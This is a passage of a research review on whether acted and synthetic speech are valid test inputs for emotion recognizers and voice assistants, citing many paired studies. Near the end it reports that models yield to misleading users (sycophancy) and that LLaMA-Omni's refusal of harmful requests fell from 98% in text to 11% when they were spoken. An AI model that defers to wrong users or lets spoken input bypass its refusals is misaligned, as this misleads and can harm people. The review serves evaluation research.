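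Listeners' agreement doesn't show that they were right, because nobody knew what many of these speakers had felt. Juslin, Laukka and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *Spontaneous vocal expressions from everyday life convey discrete emotions to listeners* by having speakers rate 384 clips of their own everyday speech. Listeners' answers matched the speakers' own about five times as often as expected by chance, and more often for intense clips. In 41% of the clips, the speaker reported a mixture of emotions, and listeners typically heard only one of the two. Acted collections usually leave out such mixtures. An actor told to sound angry expresses one emotion, so there is one correct answer, but a real caller may be angry about a missing payment and also frightened about the rent.

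### The same people reacting and acting

Pooled collections always compare different speakers. A team in Grenoble avoided this with the E-Wiz recordings, in which the same people first reacted and then acted. The participants believed they were testing language-learning software that recognized speech. They spoke commands to it (French color names and the phrase for "next page") while a hidden experimenter controlled its responses. The team produced first positive and then negative emotions by manipulating how well the participants seemed to be doing. Seven of the 17 participants were actors, and immediately afterwards they acted out the emotions they had just reported, using the same commands.

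Audibert, Aubergé and Rilliard (2008), in *How we are not equally competent for discriminating acted from spontaneous expressive speech*, used pairs of acted and spontaneous clips from four of these actors, expressing anxiety, irritation or satisfaction. Thirty-three listeners heard both clips in a pair and chose the spontaneous one. A preference for answering "authentic" can't raise a listener's score, because exactly one clip in each pair is authentic. The speaker said the same fixed command in both clips, so the difference between scripted and improvised wording, which complicates the Göttingen results, can't explain the listeners' choices.

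On sound alone, 79% of listeners were right more than half the time. If everyone had guessed, about 44% of listeners would have done so, which means the group had some ability, but not a great deal. Across sound, video and both together, individual listeners chose correctly in 33% to 81% of pairs, and the same people tended to do well with every actor. This variation is another reason not to rely on a few colleagues' opinions of whether a recording sounds real.

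Intensity explains some of the listeners' correct answers. Listeners did best on pairs in which the two versions differed most in intensity, with a correlation of 0.75 for sound alone. But one actor's two versions of irritation were about equally intense, and listeners still got 62% right. Another actor's performed irritation was clearly more intense, yet listeners got only 41% right. Similarly, in the pooled clips, matching the intensity didn't remove the difference in genuineness.

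Hiring better actors may not make acted expressions more realistic. Krahmer and Swerts (2008), in *On the Role of Acting Skills for the Collection of Simulated Emotional Speech*, expected experienced actors to come closer to real expressions than untrained people. Some of their speakers read 40 increasingly cheerful or gloomy sentences aloud and tried to feel them, which tends to produce the mood. Others, including 20 experienced actors, had to say gloomy sentences joyfully or cheerful ones sadly. Forty judges then watched each speaker's last sentence on silent video and rated the speaker's mood from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive).

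| Speakers | Positive mood | Negative mood |
|---|---|---|
| Not acting | 4.69 | 3.29 |
| Acting, untrained | 4.70 | 2.89 |
| Acting, experienced | 5.71 | 2.40 |

The experienced actors differed most from the people who weren't acting. The judges saw only faces, because the words would have revealed the mood. In a follow-up that Krahmer and Swerts describe, Czech speakers who knew no Dutch judged the sound alone, and acted expressions again seemed stronger, though by a smaller margin. However, the real moods were mild. Speakers in the gloomy condition scored only 0.27 points below people reading neutral sentences. The experiment therefore shows that experienced actors look more extreme than people in a slightly bad mood, but not that they exaggerate real despair. A tester could correct for the difference it found by asking actors for milder expressions.

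### Laughs, cries and screams

Callers also sigh, laugh and sob, and acting changes some of these sounds more than others. *Perceptual and acoustic differences between authentic and acted nonverbal emotional vocalizations* (Anikin and Lima, 2018) compared 362 acted sounds with 427 authentic ones. When 154 listeners judged whether sounds in a balanced selection of 278 were acted or authentic, they were right 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They did best with achievement, anger, fear and pleasure, which also had the largest acoustic differences. The acoustic differences were fairly small for amusement, disgust and sadness.

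Higher and more variable pitch was a sign that a sound was authentic, but in the Göttingen speech, more variable pitch was a sign of acting. Flattening the pitch of every acted recording might therefore make the sentences more realistic but the screams less realistic.

The size of these gaps is less certain than their existence. Pinheiro, Anikin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Emotional authenticity modulates affective and social trait inferences from voices* that the authentic sounds came from YouTube videos and the acted ones from published research collections. Online recordings are often poor, so listeners might partly have been distinguishing phone recordings from studio ones. Researchers also have to guess the emotion from the context, and the same person never supplies both an authentic and an acted version.

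Pinheiro and colleagues therefore recorded six people laughing and crying in the same soundproof room, both spontaneously and on purpose. Funny videos produced the real laughter. To produce real crying, the speakers recalled upsetting events or cried deliberately until the crying became genuine, and then said when it had. The 137 listeners rated the spontaneous sounds as more authentic, and they distinguished spontaneous from deliberate sounds about equally well for laughter and crying. They also thought that people who laughed or cried spontaneously were more emotionally aroused and more trustworthy. So listeners still heard a difference when the speakers and the room were the same. But the experiment didn't include anger or fear, the emotions that matter most for many safety tests, and the evidence for large gaps in those emotions still depends on the comparison with YouTube.

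In *Posed and spontaneous nonverbal vocalizations of positive emotions*, Kamiloğlu and Sauter tested 14 positive emotions with 201 listeners. The listeners recognized acted sounds better for some emotions and spontaneous ones better for others, a pattern similar to that for anger and sadness in the Göttingen speech.

### The defense of acting

All of these comparisons treat spontaneous expression as the standard. In *On the use of actor portrayals in research on emotional expression*, Scherer and Bänziger (2010) argue that this standard is partly a myth. They distinguish two influences on a voice. "Push" effects come from inside the body, as when fear tightens the muscles and raises the pitch. "Pull" effects come from the impression a speaker wants to make or other people expect. The loser of a beauty contest, for example, is probably disappointed but smiles for the winner. Scherer and Bänziger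 think almost all adult expression mixes push and pull.

They add that strong emotion is hard to record. When researchers asked Swiss residents for their most important emotion of the previous day, only 2–3% named sadness or fear. People who know they are being recorded control themselves even more, and secret recording is usually unethical. So the "natural" recordings in a collection may also be performances, made for purposes the researcher doesn't know. With an actor, the researcher at least knows the intention and can give every actor the same one.

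People do regulate their everyday speech. *Emotion in Nonverbal Communication* notes that people can hold back, delay or weaken even brief outbursts. But it doesn't follow that actors resemble customers. An actor's instructions encourage a display that anyone would recognize as anger, while a customer who needs the bank's help may try to sound reasonable.

Scherer and Bänziger also argue that actors can feel some of the emotion they portray. They recommend professional actors who use personal memories to bring on some of the emotion, so that the expression follows from it. The deliberate crying that turned into real crying shows that this can happen. The E-Wiz actors used a similar method minutes after feeling the real emotion, and three of the four could fool the less able listeners. The experienced actors in the Dutch experiment reported feeling some of the mood they were acting, more than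 the untrained actors did, but their expressions were still the most extreme. Nobody had told them to use their memories, so this isn't a fair test of the recommended method, but it does show that feeling some of the emotion isn't enough to make acting realistic.

Scherer and Bänziger's defense of acted portrayals covers less than a safety tester needs. They accept that portrayals aren't spontaneous and shouldn't be used to study spontaneous expression. They think portrayals are for studying the shared code by which people signal and recognize emotions. When a critic objected that one influential study had analyzed only 16.9% of its recordings, they replied that researchers studying a code should choose the examples that people understand best.

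Choosing clips by how easily listeners recognize the emotion is a bad way to build a test set. Larrouy-Maestri, Poeppel and Pell (2024) warn in *The Sound of Emotional Prosody* that discarding poorly recognized clips reduces a collection's acoustic variety and may make it more stereotyped. If the bank's testers keep only the recordings that everyone hears as angry, they remove the ambiguous calls on which the assistant is most likely to misjudge the caller. Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues suggest selecting clips by how authentic they sound, either alone or together with how recognizable they are.

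Juslin and colleagues accept acted recordings if listeners can't tell them from spontaneous ones and if their acoustic patterns match those of real speech expressing the same emotion. The acoustic check matters because listeners vary so much in what they notice. For this check, a tester needs some recordings of real angry callers before relying on actors to imitate them.

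## Do emotion recognizers trained on acted speech work on real speech?

People hear different emotions in acted and real voices, and speech emotion recognizers could also respond differently to the two. These programs take a recording and pick an emotion from a fixed list. Researchers have mostly trained them on actors' speech while hoping to use them on customers and patients, so many results now exist for both kinds of speech.

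### How a recognizer learns, and how researchers score it

Training starts with clips that people have labeled with an emotion. In a typical design, from *End-to-End Speech Emotion Recognition* by Deschamps-Berger, Lamel and Devillers (2021), a program measures the energy at each frequency in windows of 25 milliseconds, which turns the clip into a kind of picture. A neural network with about 219,000 adjustable numbers takes the picture as input and gives each emotion a probability. If the labeled emotion's probability is too low, training adjusts the numbers to raise it. The researchers then test the network on speakers who weren't in the training clips.

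Newer recognizers often build on a network such as WavLM, which has learned general patterns from a large amount of unlabeled speech. Researchers can leave that network unchanged and train only a small classifier on its output. An audio-language model, a language model that accepts recorded sound, needs no emotion training because a user can ask it which emotion a recording expresses.

When one emotion is much more common than the others, a program can get a high plain accuracy by always giving that emotion as its answer. Unweighted accuracy avoids this by averaging the share of clips recognized correctly within each emotion. If 90 of 100 callers are calm and 10 are angry, a program that always answers "calm" has a plain accuracy of 90% but an unweighted accuracy of (100% + 0%) / 2, or 50%, which is the chance level for two emotions. Another common score, macro-F1, also averages over emotions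 but penalizes false alarms. The score it averages for each emotion is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For anger, recall is the share of angry clips that the program calls angry, and precision is the share of its "angry" answers that are right.

A recognizer's good score on new speakers from the collection it was trained on is weak evidence of how well it will do on speech recorded by other people, elsewhere and for another purpose. Researchers therefore run cross-corpus tests, training a recognizer on one collection (a corpus) and testing it on another.

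### From actors to emergency calls

Deschamps-Berger and colleagues ran such a test with IEMOCAP and CEMO. IEMOCAP contains twelve hours of scripted and improvised conversations between pairs of professional actors, ten actors in all. The researchers used only the improvised conversations. CEMO contains real calls to a French medical emergency center, and they used clips from 485 callers. They trained the same kind of network to tell angry speech from neutral speech.

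| Trained on | Tested on | Unweighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP (actors) | IEMOCAP | 81.1% |
| CEMO (real callers) | CEMO | 76.9% |
| IEMOCAP (actors) | CEMO | 61.9% |

Real anger was not much harder to recognize for a network that had trained on it. Training on actors instead lowered accuracy on the real calls by 15 points, which is a reason to doubt acted speech as training data. A red-teamer, however, is testing a system that is already built, and wants to know whether actors can stand in for callers in the test. The actor-trained network's accuracy fell from 81.1% on actors to 61.9% on emergency calls, so testing it on more actors would have overestimated its accuracy on the calls by 19 points.

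It is unclear how much of this was due to acting. Deschamps-Berger and colleagues warn that the language and the task also changed. The IEMOCAP actors spoke American English to each other, while the callers spoke French to emergency operators. The calls also came over the phone, and their clips were much shorter, averaging 1.7 seconds compared with 4.4 for IEMOCAP.

The two datasets also define anger differently. CEMO's anger category includes annoyance and impatience, but IEMOCAP labels frustration separately, and the researchers left out the clips with that label. So the network was probably trained on fairly clear anger and then tested on a good deal of mild irritation.

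### When acted training data helped

Milner, Jalal and colleagues (2019), in *A Cross-Corpus Study on Speech Emotion Recognition*, removed the language difference by using four English collections of adult speech. Two of them, eNTERFACE and RAVDESS, are acted. They classed IEMOCAP as "elicited" because its scenes were meant to bring out emotion. MOSEI, the natural collection, contains YouTube clips from more than 1,000 speakers.

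Their summary describes both failed and successful transfer from acted to natural speech. The outcome depended on whether the network also trained on natural speech. The scores below are for six emotions in MOSEI, each treated as a yes-or-no question, so a network that had learned nothing would get 50%. (The researchers call this balanced score "weighted accuracy", the reverse of the usual naming.)

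| Training data | Score on MOSEI |
|---|---|
| eNTERFACE only | 48.5% |
| RAVDESS only | 49.4% |
| IEMOCAP only | 49.4% |
| Those three together | 48.1% |
| MOSEI only | 52.8% |
| All four together | 55.0% |
| The other three first, then MOSEI | 55.5% |
| All four, with domain adversarial training | 55.6% |

The networks did no better than chance without MOSEI in the training data. When MOSEI was included, adding the other collections raised scores by two or three points. In domain adversarial training, the network is also trained to predict which collection each clip came from, while its shared layers are adjusted to make that prediction fail. This pushes the network toward features that the collections have in common.

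Even the best score is close to chance, so the successful transfer amounts to a small improvement in a recognizer that hardly worked.

The high scores on acted collections should also be discounted somewhat. A network trained and tested on eNTERFACE scored 92.0%, but each emotion there has its own five sentences, which every speaker says, so the network could have learned to recognize the sentences instead of the emotions. *Beyond Acoustic Emotion Recognition* (2026) describes a similar problem with EMO-DB, a German collection on which a WavLM recognizer gets 92.67%. Its ten actors all say the same ten sentences, so the test sentences always appear in the training data too. Accuracy typically falls by 10 to 20 points on new sentences.

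### Have large pretrained models closed the gap?

These networks were small and trained on only a few thousand clips. Models pretrained on huge amounts of speech could depend less on how the emotional clips were recorded.

The gap between training on acted speech and training on real speech seems to have narrowed. In *Does the Voice Matter?*, Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026) tried to detect which patients' turns sounded frustrated in calls where an automated agent checks on eye patients. They trained one WavLM classifier on acted speech from IEMOCAP, filtered to sound like a phone line, and another on the patients' own calls, tested only on patients it hadn't trained on. On six calls, the actor-trained classifier scored 74.0% and the patient-trained one 76.0%. On 24 further calls, they scored 62.8% and 63.0%.

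The actor-trained classifier did not generalize to the further calls, as the researchers conclude, but the patient-trained classifier's performance dropped just as much. The comparison slightly disadvantages real speech, because there were only 714 patient turns to train on, while IEMOCAP has about 10,000. Still, training on actors instead of real speakers lowered performance by two points or less here, compared with 15 points in 2021.

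In *VoxEmo*, Zhang, Chou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (trained further) Qwen2-Audio, an audio-language model, on one collection at a time. On MSP-Podcast, a collection of podcast clips, the version trained on IEMOCAP's acted speech reached a macro-F1 of 31.5%, while the version trained on MSP-Podcast itself reached only 29.2%. This is weak evidence that acted speech is better training data for podcasts, because the researchers used the same training settings for every collection, and those settings may have suited the podcasts badly. Audio Flamingo 3, the other model they tried, got worse on the podcasts after fine-tuning, whichever collection they used.

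The gap between acted and natural *tests* is still large. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio separately on each collection, its macro-F1 averaged 66.0% on the acted collections and 40.1% on the natural ones. The version trained on MSP-Podcast scored 78.6% on CREMA-D, an acted collection, but 29.2% on MSP-Podcast itself. Part of that difference arises because CREMA-D has six possible emotions and MSP-Podcast has eight. The label "natural" is also loose, since MELD, one of the seven natural collections, uses clips of actors in the sitcom *Friends*.

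Tests that use acted speech can also be hard. *VocalAffectBench* (Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) had people perform short scripts that would make sense in several emotions, so the words gave few clues. Six current systems then chose among seven emotions for 280 clips, without any training on the collection. The best, Gemini 3.5 Flash, got 44.3% right and the average was 35.1%, compared with 14.3% for guessing. The systems answered "neutral" 45% of the time and recognized only 15% of the fearful clips. Accuracy on acted speech can therefore be 92% or 44%, depending on how the test's builders chose the sentences and whether the system was trained on them.

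### What causes the drop?

Acted and natural test sets usually differ in more than whether the speech is acted, as did the two collections that Dhamyal and colleagues compared. *AffectDF* (2026) notes that MSP-Podcast and ESD, an acted collection, also differ in speakers, wording, speaking style and recording conditions.

Michael and colleagues did the most to separate the causes. They took 150 patient turns and 150 IEMOCAP turns of roughly matching length, with about half of each set frustrated, and had the same three people label both sets. They then gave both sets to three audio-language models with no special training. Red-teamers need this kind of comparison, which tests the same finished systems on actors and real users.

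Pooled over the three models, accuracy was 8.1 points lower on the patients, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 15.6 points. The drop is probably real, but it could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

The phone line doesn't seem to be responsible. When the researchers passed acted clips through a simulated phone channel, one model's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 82.2% and another's rose from 80.0% to 83.3%.

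The actors' voices cannot be the whole explanation either. The researchers also tested the models on written transcripts alone. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the three, accuracy fell from 79.4% on actors to 71.3% on patients with recordings, and from 74.8% to 66.7% with transcripts. Both drops are 8.1 points. If acted voices were easier to interpret than real ones, the drop should have been larger with sound. The actors' words probably revealed more emotion, because they were playing emotional scenes while the patients were answering routine questions about their eyes. The models may also have been trained on IEMOCAP, as Audio Flamingo 3 was.

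Acted speech predicted the model's failure on very short turns well once the test included enough of them. About 59% of patients' turns are one or two words long, compared with 13% in the whole of IEMOCAP. Given only the transcript of a one-word turn, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 9.5% of the frustrated patients, since a transcript like "No." gives little sign of emotion. An ordinary sample of IEMOCAP would have mostly hidden this failure, but when the researchers included enough short acted turns, the model caught only 11.1% of the frustrated ones.

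The mix of emotions can change a score even when every clip is natural. Researchers built one MSP-Podcast test set by retrieving clips likely to express particular emotions. *How Attention Shapes Emotion* (2026) describes a second set that they assembled without such retrieval to check for selection bias. When Zhang and colleagues tested Audio Flamingo 3 on both, its macro-F1 fell from 30.2% on the first set to 23.4% on the second, while its accuracy rose from 41.6% to 55.7%. The second set probably contains more neutral speech, which would raise the accuracy of a model that often answers "neutral" without helping it recognize rare emotions.

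The effect of labeling is harder to separate from the effect of acting. In most acted collections, the correct answer is the emotion the actor was told to express. In natural ones, it is the emotion most listeners heard, and listeners often disagree. Some of the low scores on natural speech must therefore come from clips that have no clear answer. Michael and colleagues avoided this problem by having the same three people label both sets. All three gave the same label about as often for patient turns (78.5%) as for acted ones (82.0%).

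Mangalam and Guha (2017), in *Learning Spontaneity to Improve Emotion Recognition in Speech*, compared the improvised and scripted halves of IEMOCAP, which have the same speakers. One of their recognizers was right on 73.0% of the improvised clips and 56.8% of the scripted ones. They call the improvised half "spontaneous", but actors were performing in both halves, so the comparison is between scripted and unscripted acting. The result also goes against the idea that more natural speech is harder for machines. The labels may explain part of the gap, because annotators reached a consensus on 83.1% of improvised clips and 66.9% of scripted ones.

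None of these studies isolates the effect of acting. The Göttingen radio clips and the E-Wiz recordings come closer, because they pair real and acted versions of the same words. Researchers could use them to test whether current models, like the German listeners, miss real anger more often than acted anger.

### Do acted tests pick the right system?

A bank choosing between two recognizers could still use inflated scores from acted speech if they ranked the two in the same order as real speech would. The evidence on whether they do is limited and mixed.

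In the patient study, a test on acted speech would have led to the right choice between giving the model recordings and giving it transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored a little under five points higher with recordings than with transcripts for both actors and patients, although all its scores were lower for patients. The advantage depended on telling the model to attend to how the person sounded, and it disappeared on the patients' calls when both inputs came with the same neutral instruction.

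A prompt chosen by testing on acted clips can be the wrong one for real speech. When Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen2-Audio to transcribe a clip before naming the emotion, its score fell on 22 of the 28 acted collections but rose on six of the seven natural ones. This is probably because actors in these collections often say the same sentence in every emotion, so the words are useless or distracting, while real speakers' words help to show how they feel. A developer who tuned the prompt on acted clips would have dropped a step that helps on real speech. For Audio Flamingo 3, however, transcribing first lowered the score on nearly all the acted collections and on every natural one, so testing on acted clips would have led to the right choice.

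The ranking of the two models also varied. With each model's best of five prompts, Qwen2-Audio beat Audio Flamingo 3 on the acted CREMA-D dataset (macro-F1 of 66% against 60%) but lost on the podcasts (about 20% against 29%). When the researchers instead pooled each model's answers to all five prompts, Qwen2-Audio came first on both. Audio Flamingo 3 led with either method on IEMOCAP, which is also acted, perhaps because it had been trained on that dataset. These results are weak evidence about whether rankings on acted speech hold in general, because they cover only two models and the order changes with the prompt.

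Larger comparisons usually cover only acted or only real speech. Debaupte and colleagues ranked six systems on actors but not on real callers, and they caution against reading much into differences between systems whose margins of error overlap. Michael and colleagues tested a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on the patients' calls but not on the acted turns. It caught only 4 of 39 frustrated one-word turns from the sound, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 23 but also raised 77 false alarms. Nobody knows whether a test with actors would have revealed this drop before a clinic upgraded.

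## Do failures found with synthetic speech recur with human speech?

Text-to-speech programs can produce test recordings much faster than actors can. They can also read any sentence that a person has already recorded, which makes synthetic and human speech easy to compare. Researchers have therefore tested the same systems on the same words in both kinds of speech, though mostly with calm voices. Paired tests of this kind are still missing for acted emotion.

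### How a program produces an angry voice

Suppose the bank's testers want a furious voice to say "Cancel payment 40", and they have ten seconds of an actor shouting. A typical program first rewrites the text as it should be spoken, so "40" becomes "forty". It compresses the actor's recording into a sequence of codes, a few dozen per second, each representing a short stretch of speech. A language model then takes the text and the actor's codes and predicts the codes that would follow if the same speaker continued with the new line. Because the actor is shouting, the most likely continuation is more shouting. Other networks turn the predicted codes into a spectrum (the energy at each frequency over time) and the spectrum into sound. Some programs also accept a written instruction such as "speak angrily".

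The synthetic voice copies the anger in the reference recording. If an actor made that recording, the voice can also reproduce whatever was unrealistic about the acting.

Testers usually write tidy sentences for synthetic speech. Real callers hesitate, correct themselves, breathe audibly and talk over the other person. A tester can write an "uh" into the text, and some speech programs accept marks for a breath or a laugh, but someone has to decide where to put them. Overlapping talk requires mixing two recordings. The program also receives only the line itself, so if the line doesn't show that the caller is angry about missing rent, the program may stress the wrong words.

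*Data Augmentation for L2 English Speaking Assessment using TTS* (2026) measures part of this difference. A speech program read out answers that learners of English had written, adding some hesitations and repetitions at random. The transcripts were still shorter than those of learners speaking, and had a more varied vocabulary and more difficult words.

Such slips can worsen voice assistants' answers. *VoiceBench*, by Chen, Yue and colleagues, used GPT-4o to add common slips to 199 clean questions and Google's text-to-speech program to read them aloud. Averaged over six assistants, answer ratings fell by about 13% when the speaker corrected a word midway, 10% when the speaker said "uh", and 20% when the speaker mispronounced a word. These slips were synthetic too, so the effect with real callers may be larger or smaller, but a test without slips probably makes assistants look better than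 they are.

Listeners often notice that synthetic speech lacks some features of human speech. In *Audio Turing Test*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) played Chinese clips from five speech programs to 857 native speakers, who labeled each clip "human", "unclear" or "machine". A clip earned 1 point for "human" and half a point for "unclear". The best program, Seed-TTS, averaged about 0.4, although such programs often score nearly as well as people on the usual five-point quality scale. Listeners complained that long sentences came out word by word, without small pauses, and that the emotion was flat or didn't fit the sentence.

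Human speech probably wouldn't score a perfect 1 either. The researchers mixed in human recordings to catch inattentive listeners, and accepted listeners who recognized only one of every two. The lowest score, 0.13 for GPT-4o's voices, partly reflects a foreign accent in Chinese, so it doesn't show how those voices sound in English.

Synthetic speech is a good test input if systems fail on it where they would fail on human speech. Even a robotic voice can meet this standard, and a natural-sounding one may not, so testers need to compare the failures on synthetic speech with those on human speech.

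### The false-alarm test

*Synthesizing Speech Test Cases with Text-to-Speech?* (Lau, Tan and colleagues, 2023) compared speech recognizers' failures on synthetic and human speech. The researchers took 21,925 recordings of people reading books aloud and had four text-to-speech programs read the same texts. Five recognizers then transcribed everything. If a recognizer made a mistake on a synthetic clip but transcribed the human recording correctly, the failure was a potential false alarm, caused by the synthetic clip and irrelevant to human speakers. The researchers counted it only if at least one other recognizer also failed on the synthetic clip, which made it more likely that the clip was at fault.

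Five of the researchers also rated the quality of ten sample clips from each program on a scale from 1 to 5. The false-alarm shares below are calculated from the published counts for the two collections of recordings the researchers used.

| Speech program | Quality rating | False alarms, LJ Speech | False alarms, LibriSpeech | False alarms, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TTS | 4.6 | 9% | 23% | 17% |
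| GlowTTS | 4.6 | 17% | 30% | 24% |
| Festival | 2.2 | 22% | 33% | 28% |
| Espeak | 1.6 | 27% | 35% | 32% |

The article's introduction calls such figures shares of the *failed* clips, but the counts show that they are shares of *all* clips. A tester wants to know what share of the failures are false alarms, and that share must be higher. For example, if a recognizer failed on half of Espeak's clips, false alarms on 32% of all clips would be 64% of the failures.

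The clearer text-to-speech programs caused fewer false alarms, but quality ratings don't reliably predict how many a program will cause. GlowTTS caused about 40% more than Google TTS, although the two had the same rating.

Synthetic and human speech can produce similar average error rates even when different clips fail. On LJ Speech, the recognizer Wav2vec2 had a word error rate of 8% on Google's synthetic voice and 7.8% on the human reader. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the text. But 850 of the 9,925 synthetic clips, or 8.6%, were false alarms, meaning that they failed but the human recordings of the same text didn't. The averages were probably still close because the human recordings caused errors on other clips.

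Lau and colleagues listened to 500 false alarms. Often the text-to-speech program had dropped a consonant or an ending, so that "officers" sounded like "offices" and "asked" like "ask". Other errors seem less specific to synthetic speech. For example, one recognizer wrote "tole" for "toll", and the two words sound the same in any voice.

The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict false alarms from the text alone. Each text could cause up to 20 false alarms, one for each pairing of a speech program with a recognizer, and the network had to flag the texts that caused more than ten. On texts not used in training, 98.3% of its flags were correct, and it flagged 96.4% of the texts it should have. Its accuracy was 98.5%, compared with 78% for a program that never flagged anything.

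That is impressive, but the test texts came from the same two collections, with the same programs and recognizers, and Lau and colleagues warn that the network may do worse elsewhere. Using it to filter a test set could also make the test too easy, much as keeping only clearly angry recordings would. Recognizers that get a sentence wrong when a program reads it may also get it wrong when a caller with a cold reads it, even if they got it right for one clear audiobook reader. Dropping all such sentences would remove those failures from the test.

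### Failures that only human speech triggers

The false-alarm test starts from synthetic clips that failed, so it never examines the synthetic clips that passed. Comparing both recordings of every sentence gives four possible outcomes:

| | Human recording fails | Human recording passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Synthetic clip fails** | Failure that the test finds | False alarm |
| **Synthetic clip passes** | Failure that the test misses | No failure |

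Missed failures are the worst outcome for a safety test, and a low false-alarm share doesn't rule them out. The share can even be low because a recognizer often fails on human speech. The recognizer Vosk had false alarms on 21% of LJ Speech clips but only 6% of LibriSpeech clips, because it did so badly on LibriSpeech's human readers that few of its synthetic failures could count as false. Lau and colleagues excluded those results for this reason, though a milder version of the problem could affect any recognizer that makes many errors on human speech.

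Tests with synthetic speech can miss many failures. *Synthetic Twins* (Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues, 2026) cites a test called WildASR, in which real children's speech produced almost six times as many errors as synthetic children's speech.

Tuncer and colleagues also ran the most detailed paired test so far. They took 507 recordings of Turkish volunteers reading sentences on their own devices and made increasingly close synthetic copies. They started with a stock voice, then cloned each speaker's voice from another of their recordings, and then added the original's background noise and frequency balance, which they call the channel. Six speech recognizers transcribed every version.

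The table gives results for some of the copies. The gap is the average difference in word error rate between the copies and the real recordings. The correlation shows how well the copies predict which sentences are hard, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (the same order of difficulty). The worth of a set of copies is the number of randomly drawn real recordings that would estimate the real error rate equally well.

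| Copies | Gap | Correlation | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| XTTS, stock voice | 5.8 points | 0.38 | 9 |
| Chatterbox, stock voice | 2.7 points | 0.41 | 56 |
| Chatterbox, cloned voice | 3.4 points | 0.55 | 21 |
| Chatterbox, cloned voice and channel | 1.4 points | 0.50 | 122 |
| VoxCPM2, cloned voice | 10.2 points | 0.62 | 3 |

Cloning the speaker's voice helped predict which sentences were hard, but it didn't reliably bring the error rate closer to the rate on real speech. VoxCPM2's clones sounded most like the speakers, according to a program that measures voice similarity, and they best predicted which sentences were hard. But their error rates were 10 points below those on real speech, so a tester using them would find many of the problem sentences while greatly underestimating how often problems occur.

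Generic noise had the opposite effect. Adding it to speech from Piper, another program whose voice was too easy, brought the error rate close to the rate for human speech but lowered the correlation from 0.48 to about 0.40. Tuning a synthetic test to match the real failure rate can therefore make it worse at finding the failures that occur with human speech.

False alarms also persisted in this newer speech. With XTTS, recognizers failed only on the synthetic copy in 23% to 29% of cases, depending on the version.

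The copies were much better at ranking recognizers. The six recognizers always ranked in the same order on the Chatterbox copies as on the real recordings. With 19 recognizers and all three programs, roughly 89% to 98% of pairs of recognizers kept their order, and about 87% to 93% did on a second Turkish collection. This may not hold everywhere, since Tuncer and colleagues also cite an earlier test, 2M-BELEBELE, in which speech from a different program ranked three recognizers unreliably.

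### Do assistants' scores carry over, or only their ranking?

A voice assistant that mishears a word may still answer the request well. Chen and colleagues compared six assistants on 200 questions, using both recordings that people had made on their own devices and synthetic versions of the same questions. A language model rated the answers from 1 to 5.

| Assistant | Human recordings | Synthetic speech |
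|---|---|---|
| Recognizer plus text model | 4.04 | 4.22 |
| DiVA | 3.54 | 3.64 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 3.46 | 3.67 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 3.43 | 3.46 |
| VITA | 2.15 | 3.21 |
| Mini-Omni | 2.02 | 2.23 |

The ranking was the same for synthetic and human speech, except that DiVA and LLaMA-Omni, which were close on both, swapped places. But every assistant did better on synthetic speech, and VITA did so much better that a buyer relying on the synthetic results would have seriously misjudged it. It was nearly as good as Qwen2-Audio on synthetic speech but nearly as bad as Mini-Omni on human speech. Chen and colleagues suspect that VITA had trained on too little speech to cope with the noisier human recordings. If so, adding noise to the synthetic clips might have exposed the weakness.

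Ratings on individual questions agreed less between human and synthetic speech than the ranking of assistants did. The correlation between an assistant's ratings on the human and synthetic versions of the questions ranged from 0.39 for VITA to 0.71. Some of that disagreement is probably chance, because an assistant may answer the same recording differently each time.

Other assistants showed smaller differences. *TELEVAL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them on Chinese small talk, using human and synthesized recordings of the same content. Scores out of 100 differed by 0.8 to 2.1 points, some higher on human speech and some lower. The top three kept their order, while the bottom two, nearly tied on the human recordings at 29.25 and 29.27, swapped places. *SCENEBench* (Iyer, Wang and Koyejo, 2026) also found that the overall ranking of five models mostly held on natural recordings.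 This is weak evidence because the study used only 20 natural clips per task, and most of its artificial clips were altered or overlaid sounds rather than synthetic speech.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with a user who is wrong. In one paired test of this failure, a synthetic voice was about as good a stand-in for a human speaker as another person would have been. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) describes the test, in which three people and a speech program read out the same 100 math problems. On a score for giving in to misleading users, Qwen2-Audio got 70.2 with the synthetic voice and an average of 70.0 with the three people (range 66.5 to 73.1). The other model tested, a small version of GPT-4o, rarely gave in to anyone. The largest gap between the synthetic and human voices on any score was about six points, and the three people differed from each other by more than ten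 points on that score.

That makes sense, because a misleading suggestion is misleading in any voice. By the same reasoning, some failures on harmful requests may carry over to human speech. LLaMA-Omni refused 98% of AdvBench's harmful requests in writing but only 11% when Google's text-to-speech program spoke them. Chen and colleagues had no human recordings of those requests, so it is not yet known how close the refusal rate for human speech would be to 11%.

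### When the meaning is in the voice

Synthetic speech is a less certain substitute for human speech when a system has to respond to *how* something was said. *Prosodic ABX* (2026) tests how well speech models distinguish utterances by features such as pitch and stress, using both natural and synthetic speech. Models ranked similarly on both for Japanese pitch accent (correlation 0.81). The correlation was 0.52 for Mandarin tones. For English stress, it was 0.61 with one speech synthesizer and not reliably above zero with another. The test covered few models, so the lower figures are very uncertain.

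In VoiceBench, assistants did worse with less common accents, such as Indian English, and the drop was larger with real speakers than with synthetic accents. Chen and colleagues think the synthetic accents were too close to standard English. But the real and synthetic speakers asked different questions, which may explain part of the gap.

For *WildSpeech-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 questions that people had typed to ChatGPT and used CosyVoice, a speech program, to read them in the voices of children, adults and elderly people. The difficulty of another 100 questions lay in a pause, a stressed word, a tone, a stutter or a similar-sounding word. They found these too difficult to synthesize, so they recorded two native speakers.

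Qwen2.5-Omni ranked second of five assistants overall but last on the human-recorded questions, where it scored 4.46 out of 10 against GPT-4o's 6.01. Those questions were also different and deliberately tricky, so this isn't evidence that a human voice caused the drop. To find out, someone would have to synthesize the same 100 questions and compare the scores.

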